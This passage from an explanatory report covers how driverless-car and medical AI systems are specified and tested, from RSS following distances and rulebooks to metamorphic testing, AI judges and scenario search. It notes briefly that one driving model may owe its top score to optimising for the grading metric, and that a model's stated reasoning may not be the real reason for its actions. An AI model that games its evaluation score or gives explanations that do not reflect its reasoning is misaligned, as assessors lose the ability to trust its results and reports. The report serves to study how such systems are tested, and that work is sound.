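| Front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s², instead of 8 | 25.4 m |
| Response time is 1.5 seconds, instead of 0.5 | 73.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

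A manufacturer that claimed better brakes could thus cut the required gap by more than two thirds. A wrong assumption can also make the formula unsafe. If engineers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², they will accept a gap of 25.4 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could need 15 metres more than it has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of c makes the model more reliable but leads to very defensive driving. A car that treated every vehicle ahead as able to stop instantly could not keep up with normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to set the values, and to allow different ones for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads.

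Under the model, a car that is too close to the one in front must respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. The three researchers prove that a car which always does this never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of this argument for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

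Real roads contain events outside these assumptions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, points out that under RSS the car is not responsible for a collision if another driver cuts in recklessly. It adds that the required braking can be quite harsh. If the intent is that pedestrians and passengers are unharmed, avoiding blame is not enough. RSS captures one part of that intent precisely and leaves the rest to other rules.

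### When rules conflict

Rules sometimes conflict. For example, a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which it may not cross. The lane is too narrow for the car to pass safely within it, but the opposite lane is empty.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for handling such conflicts, developed at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and should otherwise reflect how badly the car breaks the rule. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess, so that a car that has to speed does so briefly and only slightly. The rulebook ranks the rules, though it need not rank every pair.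 One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if for every rule on which x does worse there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better.

The car behind the cyclist has three options, with invented scores:

| Option | Collision | Clearance missing | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 s | 0 s |
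| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

If the rulebook ranks collisions highest, then clearance from the cyclist, then the solid line, then delay, the car stays behind the cyclist, however long the delay. If delay ranks above the line, the car crosses the line. If the rulebook does not rank the line and delay against each other, the designers may choose either staying behind or crossing, but squeezing past is still worse than both. An oncoming car would give crossing a collision score above zero, which would make it the worst option under all three orders.

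Somebody still has to choose the order. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video of almost this situation. The road had solid double yellow lines, the cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, and the passenger had an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on context. The researchers propose allowing limited departures from the law where strict obedience would undermine important values. Twelve of the experts were academics and the rest worked in industry, so the study cannot show what cyclists or the wider public would accept.

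Another option is to write exceptions into the rule itself. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a system in which "do not cross a solid line" carries an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A test cannot check "caution" until somebody defines it in terms of speed and visibility. No single priority order suits every situation, either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with rulebooks, treats its priority orders only as reference points and includes a procedure that swaps the priorities of groups of rules until they best match people's judgements of example drives. The resulting order also reflects the preferences of the people who made those judgements.

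A rulebook can look more complete than it is if it includes rules that cannot be violated. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) publishes a catalogue of 25 rules with their thresholds. The threshold for sideways clearance from a cyclist, for example, starts at 1.5 metres and grows with speed, subject to a scaling factor. In the published list, two of the rules, on turn signals and lane selection, are advisory entries that no drive can violate. A car that never signals would pass both, so an assessor should ask for evidence that a drive can fail each rule.

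### Comparison with a human driver

Some engineers ask what a competent, careful human driver would have done, rather than listing rules. A reference-driver model simulates that driver, with a reaction time and a braking rate, in the same scenario as the machine. According to Suryana and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe use such models for scenarios where another car cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane, or the car in front slows down. A machine that does better than the model counts as safer than a competent and careful driver.

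The verdict depends on how the reference driver is defined. In a hypothetical case, an automated car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian who steps out 14 metres ahead. A reference driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would stop in 13.25 metres, 7 while reacting and 6.25 while braking. With the same braking, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds would need 18.25 metres and would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The collision therefore counts as preventable only if the test uses the first driver.

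Both models also assume that the driver arrives at 10 metres per second. A careful driver who had seen the parked van might have slowed to 6 metres per second, and would then have stopped in less than 10 metres even with the slower reaction. A model that covers only reactions leaves out this foresight, which is arguably the larger part of being careful.

People disagree about more than reaction times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that what counts as careful depends on social norms, which change over time. Censi and colleagues want cars to fit local driving habits, and Burton and colleagues note that attitudes to acceptable safety differ between countries. It might also be reasonable to hold a machine with sensors on every side to a higher standard than a person, who can look in only one direction at a time.

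Suryana and colleagues point to a further limit. In the United Nations scenarios, everybody benefits if the car avoids the crash, so there is little to argue about. Deciding how the car should behave behind the cyclist means weighing one person's convenience against another's comfort and a traffic law, and specifying a reaction time doesn't help with that.

### Specifications drafted by language models

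Companies write most of their requirements in ordinary language, and translating these into temporal logic is slow and error-prone. Language models can produce a first draft. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a model, through repeated rounds of prompting and checking, turns plain English into a program that monitors a system. Ferrando argues that people still need to vet such translations, because language models misread context and their output is not guaranteed to be correct.

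A draft formula can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose a model translates "stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians" using "eventually" instead of "always". A car that records distances of 6.0, 3.5, 0 and 3.1 metres has hit somebody. Under "always", the score is based on the smallest distance, so the car gets 0 − 2 = −2 and fails, but under "eventually" it is based on the largest, so the car gets 6.0 − 2 = 4.0 and passes.

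In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) list checks that every generated specification should go through. Engineers should check that the syntax is correct, that the data types match, and that some behaviour can satisfy the formula. They should also trace each formula back to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. The formula with "eventually" would pass the first three checks. A person would have to notice the error when tracing the formula back to the English sentence, or run the formula on a recording of a known collision and see that the recording passes.

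An assessor most needs to know how often models make such errors, but Ferrando's paper sets out a research programme rather than an experiment and gives no error rate. A useful rate would count formulas with the wrong meaning as well as those a computer rejects, and would be compared with the rate for engineers doing the same translations by hand. Language models may save time on drafting, but without that comparison a manufacturer has no basis for skipping the human review.

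### Can a specification ever be complete?

All these methods face the objection that nobody can write a complete specification for an open world. Burton and colleagues think it is impossible to fully describe even the environment in which a driverless car operates in a city, because it is crowded, unpredictable and changes over time, partly as people adapt their behaviour to the cars. Zheng and colleagues accept that engineers cannot completely specify the behaviour of systems with learned components. If so, a car could satisfy every written rule and still do something terrible that no rule covers.

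The objection is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it is a weaker argument against writing specifications, because even a partial one can exclude a harm that someone has identified. RSS rules out running into the car in front, under stated assumptions, without describing every road where that might happen. Censi and colleagues make incompleteness a design principle and quote the maxim that "good specifications specify little". Their rulebook for the obstacle in the road deliberately leaves some choices open while ruling out the worse ones.

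The rule about stopping 2 metres short of detected pedestrians failed to protect the child half hidden at the corner of the van. Once engineers have identified that danger, they can require a car to approach any hidden spot slowly enough to stop before reaching it. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car 5 metres from the corner would have to be travelling at less than about 25 km/h. A test can check this on any street with a parked vehicle, whether or not a child is there. This speed rule would not protect a cyclist from a passenger who opens the car door without looking, so engineers would need to identify that danger separately.

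## How can a response be judged when no single right answer is known?

Engineers can test whether a car approaches a parked van slowly enough because someone realised a child might be hidden behind it and wrote a speed rule. Much of what these systems do has no such rule, so a tester has nothing to compare the output with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), it arises when the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

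A car on a street has too many acceptable responses to list. A scan usually has one correct reading, but confirming it may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. When no formal property can determine whether a response is acceptable, testers can check how a system's answers change when its input changes, compare the system with others, or ask human or AI judges.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T.Y. Chen proposed in 1998, compares a system's answers to two related inputs. The tester changes an existing input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the right answer, even if nobody knows what that answer is. The tester then runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship, called a metamorphic relation.

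*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A program marks lesions in an image I, and the tester extends the image with an independent region to make I′. The program should still mark every lesion it marked in I, so detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′). No radiologist has to count the patient's lesions. If one of three marks disappears, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The test does not reveal which, since the lost mark could have been a false alarm.

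In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) applied a similar relation to Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, and the software discards those outside the drivable area before it looks for obstacles. A few extra points outside that area, from dust or an insect, should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. Zhou and Sun added 10 random points outside the drivable area to each of 1,000 recorded frames and counted the obstacles that Apollo found before and after. A normal frame holds more than 100,000 points. With 10 extra points, the count fell in 2.7 per cent of frames, and in one frame Apollo no longer detected a pedestrian. The count fell in 12.1 per cent of frames with 100 extra points and in 33.5 per cent with 1,000.

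The researchers reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018, and the Apollo team confirmed it nine days later. Between those dates, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but the researchers had no access to Uber's software, so their result does not explain that crash. Their test also left out the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might have compensated for an obstacle missed in a single frame. But counting obstacles also hides some faults, because a frame that lost a pedestrian and gained a phantom car would pass. The result is now out of date for Apollo, but the method found these faults without anyone labelling any obstacles.

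A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because a detector that misses the half-hidden child in both frames satisfies the relation, and so does one that never detects anything. Testers can catch some of these systems with edits that must change the answer. For the car, moving the pedestrian from the pavement into the lane should change the plan. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* uses both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not, because a model that ignores a changed condition and repeats a memorised answer would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

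### When the relation itself is wrong

A violation is evidence of a fault only if the relation is true. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained partly on mirror-reversed chest X-rays, which its developers considered reasonable because COVID-19 affects both lungs symmetrically. A tester could use that assumption to define a relation: mirroring an X-ray should not change the diagnosis. The relation would be false for a system that reports which lung contains a tumour.

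Relations derived from traffic rules can also be wrong in some situations. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive relations from German and Californian rules, edit recorded driving videos to match, and test six driving networks on the edited videos. In one relation, the car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears at the roadside, which is wrong if it is already travelling at 40 km/h. In another, it should keep its speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if it is waiting at the junction. To avoid this, the researchers apply each relation only to suitable recordings, such as those in which the car exceeds the limit.

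Three specialists endorsed more than 93 per cent of the relations, but the verdicts based on them were less convincing. Fifteen licensed drivers watched 118 pairs of original and edited videos and judged whether the networks' speed and steering were reasonable. Their judgements matched the verdicts in 66.2 per cent of cases. The relations flagged 44.1 per cent of cases and the drivers 48.3 per cent, so random flagging at those rates would have produced agreement about half the time. In one case, a network kept its speed when snow was added to the video, which broke the relation but seemed fine to the drivers. In another, a network slowed for a red light, as the relation required, but the drivers thought it should have stopped.

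The drivers also agreed only weakly with one another, so faulty relations may not explain all the alarms they judged unjustified. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) defends imperfect relations on the grounds that a violation may still point to flawed behaviour. That defence is reasonable for debugging, because the drivers judged about two thirds of AutoMT's alarms justified and an engineer can review and dismiss the rest. Such alarms would be a poor basis for failing a car at certification.

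Testers must also decide how large a difference counts. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring equal detections before and after an edit produces many false alarms, because the results drift slightly. Valle and colleagues show how much the tolerance matters in tests of five robot policies that follow written instructions, using two simulated robots and four tasks such as picking up an object. Starting from 1,864 successful runs, they made five changes to each. Replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an object away from the target or changing the brightness should barely change the arm's path, while negating the instruction or moving the target should alter it. They compared paths by Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back. They also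 checked separately whether the robot had reached its goal.

| Distance limit | Failures found by relations only | By goal check only | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The relations flagged 77 per cent of the 9,320 changed runs at the strictest limit and 25 per cent at the loosest. These rates largely reflect where the researchers set the limits, not how often the robots failed. The limits were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, which would give violation rates of very roughly 80, 50 and 20 per cent. The kinds of failure are more informative. In a sample of 192 described by two experts, the goal check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the relations also exposed collisions, unstable movements and roundabout paths in runs that had reached the goal.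 Even so, an arm's new route around an added cup is not a failure if the intent is only that the mug arrives intact.

### Comparing independent systems

In differential testing, engineers give the same input to two or more systems built for the same task and investigate the cases where they disagree. It suits questions with one answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a pedestrian is in the lane. It is less useful for driving decisions, because one car may brake for the pedestrian while another steers around them, and both are right.

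The method depends on the systems making different mistakes. In an invented example, two scan readers each miss 10 per cent of tumours. If their errors are independent, both miss the same tumour 1 per cent of the time, and their disagreement reveals the 18 per cent of tumours that only one of them misses. If each reader misses a share p of tumours and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). This is 5.5 per cent when ρ = 0.5 and rises to 10 per cent when ρ = 1, at which point the readers never disagree about a tumour.

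Shared training data raises ρ, since two networks that have never seen a rare kind of tumour will probably both miss it. Developers can create this dependence without meaning to. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes three driving models, Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA, that different teams submitted to a public challenge run by Waymo, the driverless-car company. All three build on the language model Qwen2.5 and were trained on Waymo's challenge data, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between models with nothing in common.

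### Scores from human raters

The same Waymo dataset includes driving grades meant to allow for more than one right answer. It consists of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. To create the grades, trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must show appropriate driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together.

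A program then gives any new path a rater feedback score by comparing its position after 3 and 5 seconds with each rated path. For a rated path that starts at 11 metres per second or more, the new path may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind and 1 metre to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. Inside them, the new path receives the rated path's score s. Outside, it receives

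s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the larger of the two deviations, each divided by its limit. The program takes the best result among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

Suppose that after 3 seconds a new path is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, and no other rated path is near. Then r is 1.5, and the new path scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2, at that point. If it is back within the limits at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there, and its overall score is the average, 6.6.

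The usual alternative measures the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took. A car that steered around the van would score badly on this measure if the recorded driver had braked. Xu and colleagues found that the two measures were only mildly related across 19 submissions to the challenge. A model called WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but a much lower rater score than most.

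The rater score allows for several good answers, but only those near the three rated paths. A safe path unlike any of them gets 4, the same as a wrong turn. The tolerances are also wide enough for a collision to go unpenalised. System A, the hypothetical car that stopped half a metre too late for the pedestrian, was travelling at 10 metres per second. At that speed, the limits ahead and behind are about 3.8 and 6.8 metres. If the best rated path stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian, system A stops only 2.5 metres beyond that point and receives a perfect 10.

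Waymo's engineers tested the score by training a model on rare scenes, adding cameras and sampling several paths, all of which they expected to help. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, which shows that it matches their expectations but not that it predicts crashes. Developers can also train a model to raise the score directly. Poutine used the score as its reward during training and reached 7.986, the highest of the results that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, so part of its lead may come from optimising for the score rather than from better driving.

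### AI models as judges

People grade slowly, so some researchers hand part of the judging to AI models. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that each edited video still showed the same type of road, and a separate tool, based on an image-and-text model, to check that the intended change was visible. Fewer than half of the videos passed these two checks and a third on the logic of the relation. The drivers then rated the realism of 118 pairs that had passed, and rated only 64.5 per cent above neutral. In one pair, the editing software had removed roadside trees to make room for pedestrians. Realism covers more than the tools were checking, so the remaining 35.5 per cent is not their error rate, but people clearly noticed problems that the AI checks missed.

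An AI judge also checks only what its instructions cover. A language model checked the relation about the 50 km/h sign by answering three questions: whether the traffic rule mentioned each element, whether the relation matched the rule, and whether the relation's parts were consistent. None of the questions covered how fast the car was already going.

A judge can be tested by how often it agrees with people, but this percentage misleads when failures are rare. If people accept 95 of 100 runs, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 95 per cent of the time and catches none of the five failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. For this judge both are 0.95, so kappa is zero. Assessors should also measure the share of failures a judge catches, since missing a failure is worse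 than rejecting an acceptable run.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, so a judge built on one could pass a borderline drive and then fail it the next time. Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result steadier, but it doesn't correct consistent errors, such as overlooking near misses. A new version of the model can shift every grade at once. For example, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from 0 to 100, and another version might use that scale differently. Teams can freeze the version and, whenever they replace it, run the new one on stored cases that people have already graded.

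### Explanations and reasoning traces

All these judgements concern what a system did, but a car can stop in the right place because it misclassified the van's shadow as an obstacle. Some driving models generate a short text, or reasoning trace, before they plan a path, but this text may not give the real reason for the path. A model could produce "slowing for the pedestrian" because that sentence usually accompanies braking in the training data, and still plan its path from the shadow.

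A tester can check whether the car's stated reason drove its action by editing the recording to remove only the pedestrian in one version and only the shadow in another. If the car stops only when the shadow is there, the pedestrian was not the reason it stopped, even if that explanation sounded sensible. The tester can also rewrite the car's explanation and see whether its path changes.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) treats the influence of reasoning on a driving model's path as adjustable. It compares seven fixed weights in a model called Alpamayo 1.5 and a controller that picks a weight for each scene. If engineers can adjust this influence, the presence of a reasoning trace does not establish that the reasoning controlled the car. Models can also produce good paths without a trace. In Waymo's challenge, the three models that wrote out their reasoning scored 7.556,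 7.736 and 7.986, while two that generated paths by a different technique, diffusion, scored 7.717 and 7.779. *NoRD* (2026) presents a model designed to drive without reasoning.

Experiments on images give more direct reason for doubt. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2020 study in which Agarwal and colleagues showed that erasing the relevant object from a photograph often left a model's answer unchanged, while editing an irrelevant background could reverse it. The medical equivalent is to erase a lesion from a scan and check whether the model still reports it. If it does, the model probably did not rely on the lesion.

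A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the reader may have reacted to traces of the editing. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* therefore calls for a control edit of the same shape, made with the same tool, elsewhere on the same image. If erasing the lesion changes the answer on 70 of 100 scans and the control edit changes it on 30, only the difference of 40 is good evidence that the reader uses the lesion. The paper also asks for edits around the lesion's edge, for editing tools held back until the test, and for physicians to check that every sign of disease is gone, without knowing which images were edited.

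It is difficult to erase a lesion from a mammogram convincingly. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a test in which a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience examined 70 mammograms from which software had removed the lesions, mixed with 30 real healthy ones. The edited and real images received broadly similar ratings, but the edits had introduced some perceptible differences, and their quality was lower for larger lesions. The researchers chose not to compare their classifier's answers before and after the edits because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

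## How are situations that nobody scripted found and tested?

A tester can edit a recording or compare two scan readers only in situations that somebody has thought to test. Accidents also happen in situations that nobody considered, so engineers try to find these before the public encounters them and to estimate how many they have missed.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the car industry's standard on functional insufficiencies, divides them into gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and technical limits, such as a camera's range. These insufficiencies are harmless until a "triggering condition" activates them. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The older standard, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that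 make the car depart from it.

The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The scenario of the child half hidden behind the van was unknown and hazardous until somebody thought of it, when it became known and hazardous. Once engineers have added a speed rule and confirmed that it works, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous. The fourth group contains harmless scenarios that nobody has thought of.

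Testing is meant to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, explain that engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and modify the system where that risk is too high. For unknown scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of a group is the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A car that mishandles one common roadworks layout may hurt more people than one that mishandles a hundred very rare events.

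Nobody can count the unknown group, so engineers cannot directly measure whether it has shrunk. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so others must set the threshold. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard's definitions of two key terms, "hazard" and "hazardous behaviour", as circular because each relies on the other. Two manufacturers could therefore sort the same scenario differently.

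### From a description to a test

Engineers usually develop a scenario through three levels of detail, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls functional, logical and concrete. The values in this example are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches |
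| Logical: variables with ranges | Car's speed 5 to 14 m/s; distance to the pedestrian 10 to 40 m; walking speed 0.5 to 3 m/s |
| Concrete: one value for each variable | 10 m/s; 20 m; 1.5 m/s |

The obvious way to choose concrete tests is to take values at regular intervals across each range. Ten car speeds, seven distances and six walking speeds give 420 tests. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which tests chosen this way left out scenarios more critical than any they included. For example, a detector might fail to detect the pedestrian in front of a lamp post only when they emerge 22 to 24 metres ahead, and tests at 20 and 25 metres would miss this.

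Smaller steps would catch the lamp post, but they would not help with a factor missing from the list. For example, the pedestrian might be carrying a large mirror that reflects an empty street into the car's camera. The 420 tests cover 100 per cent of the listed combinations, but none includes a mirror. Engineers write the list themselves, so they could raise their coverage by deleting a variable. Adding "carried object" to the list would deal with the mirror but not with any other missing factor.

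How to demonstrate that tests cover a whole operational design domain "remains undetermined", according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The paper proposes grouping variables and using physical laws to work out how they depend on each other, so that fewer combinations need checking. This makes the task manageable, but only for variables somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues report that tests based on the variety of inputs, or on how much of a neural network they activate, provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

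Recordings of real traffic contain situations that nobody listed, but most recordings are uneventful. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that the recording car never moves in 20.44 per cent of the recorded slices in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and that 30.39 per cent of the opening frames show no other road user within 10 metres.

### Searching for failures

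The simplest search picks a random value from each range. It does not depend on assumptions about which combinations are dangerous, but if one combination in 100,000 causes a crash, finding one takes about 100,000 runs on average.

Optimisation uses the result of each test run to choose the next. Engineers define a score for closeness to failure, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps, mixes their parameter values, makes small random changes and runs the new versions. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a similar method, in which a program predicts where the car could go next, picks out moments when it nearly failed and tries small variations around them. In the CARLA simulator, this exposed 128.70 per cent more failures than a random approach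 and 38.09 per cent more than a leading failure predictor. Searches like these can still miss a failure if similar scenarios produce no near misses.

Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely route to a failure. A program controls the surroundings and chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances. Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian suddenly sprints, which has a probability of one in a million, or if three independent disturbances coincide, each with a probability of one in ten. The program learns to choose the second route because it is more likely, at one in a thousand. Its choice depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that engineers supply.

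Other methods generate whole scenes. Language models can write dangerous scenarios, but *SPHINX* (2026) points out that their knowledge of traffic may not match the weaknesses of the system under test. Wu and colleagues instead train a generator on ordinary traffic, then use feedback from simulated drives to make its opening scenes more likely to become critical for one driving system. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues also generate scenes to challenge a specific system, then retrain it on them. One system, DiffusionDrive, crashed in 37.5 per cent of runs on a safety benchmark before retraining and 19.2 per cent afterwards. Scenes used for retraining are no longer independent evidence, so an assessor needs new ones.

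A learned world model replaces the simulator with a generative network that predicts, often as video, how a scene will develop after each possible action by the car. The network learns from recordings how a pedestrian reacts to a braking car, so engineers don't have to program the reaction.

### How many of the failures are realistic?

A search that rewards every collision will soon find some in which another car rams the car under test. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) aimed to exclude these. It tested two learned driving controllers in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator, on a two-lane highway with one other car. A program learned to cause collisions by driving the other car, and a genetic algorithm then replayed its manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. Rules in signal temporal logic discarded any collision in which the other car had cut in or braked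 too close, or had accelerated into the test car from behind.

With a budget of 4,000 evaluations, the method found roughly 200 distinct failures in each controller, which fell into about 12 patterns. That was 60 to 70 per cent more than the learned adversary found without the genetic algorithm. All of these failures count as valid under the rules, but the rules are lenient towards the other driver. When both cars are travelling at the same speed v, the required distance is 0.2v + 5 metres. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), that is 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds of travel. Another driver could cut in that close and brake, and the collision would still count against the test car. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the car ahead could avoid the collision, so the failure reveals a real weakness, but the rules do not show how often people drive like that.

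In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulation. They classed 230 as valid failures of the driving system and 299 as plausible dangerous events without a confirmed failure. The other 690, or 57 per cent, were artefacts of the simulation, such as a car that might brake hard because two roads on the simulated map did not connect. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events as test evidence.

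| Basis for choosing | Coverage of listed features | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Combined score | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing events for coverage filled more than half the set with artefacts. The researchers designed the combined score themselves, and it does well partly because it penalises events they consider likely artefacts. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 events, they matched exactly in only 41 per cent of cases (kappa 0.28), mainly because of disagreements about which failures were duplicates. The check did confirm the labels for artefacts.

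Simulators that generate their worlds don't always produce the test that engineers request. Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from a simulator with generated camera images, under conditions such as rain at night, and 304 ran to completion. The simulator completed 174 of 180 runs at 5 seconds and 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds, so dangers that build up slowly may be the hardest to test this way. If engineers ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get daytime traffic with no pedestrians, they should not count the run towards coverage of rainy nights.

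### From failures to a failure rate

If a search finds 200 failures in 4,000 runs, the car does not fail 5 per cent of the time on the road, because the search went looking for trouble. Importance sampling also tests dangerous cases more often than they occur, but it corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate after n tests is

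(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not.

In an invented example, one in 10,000 cut-ins on real roads is dangerously close. Testers simulate 1,000 cut-ins and make half of them this close. The car crashes in 50 of the 500 close ones and in none of the others. Each close test has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one crash in 100,000 cut-ins. Tests that followed real frequencies would need about 100,000 runs on average to produce one crash.

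The weights depend on the model of traffic. If close cut-ins are really five times as common as the model assumes, the true rate is one crash in 20,000, and running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the model omits a kind of event, that event's p is zero, so a crash in such a test would add nothing to the estimate.

Models can also be wrong because they treat conditions as independent. Suppose roads are wet 10 per cent of the time and 1 per cent of pedestrians run across. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent for a running pedestrian on a wet road. But if 5 per cent of pedestrians run when it is wet, the true figure is 0.5 per cent. ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such dependence when they argue that risk is low because a scenario is rare. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to measure it with data from customers' cars, though in 2024 they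 still described the statistical method as an open question.

Keeping the results for different conditions separate makes a wrong traffic model easier to correct. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) splits the operational design domain into situations by factors such as weather and lighting, and estimates a component's reliability in each. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 10 per cent in rain misses 1.9 per cent overall if one encounter in ten happens in rain, and 4.6 per cent if four in ten do. Engineers who have both rates can recalculate the overall rate for a wetter city without repeating the tests.

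### Estimating what nobody has seen

No weighting can include an event that is missing from the model, but a log of ordinary driving gives a rough idea of how common such events are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces this method of estimation to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the Enigma cipher. In an invented example, a test fleet logs 10,000 encounters, and 50 kinds of event appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

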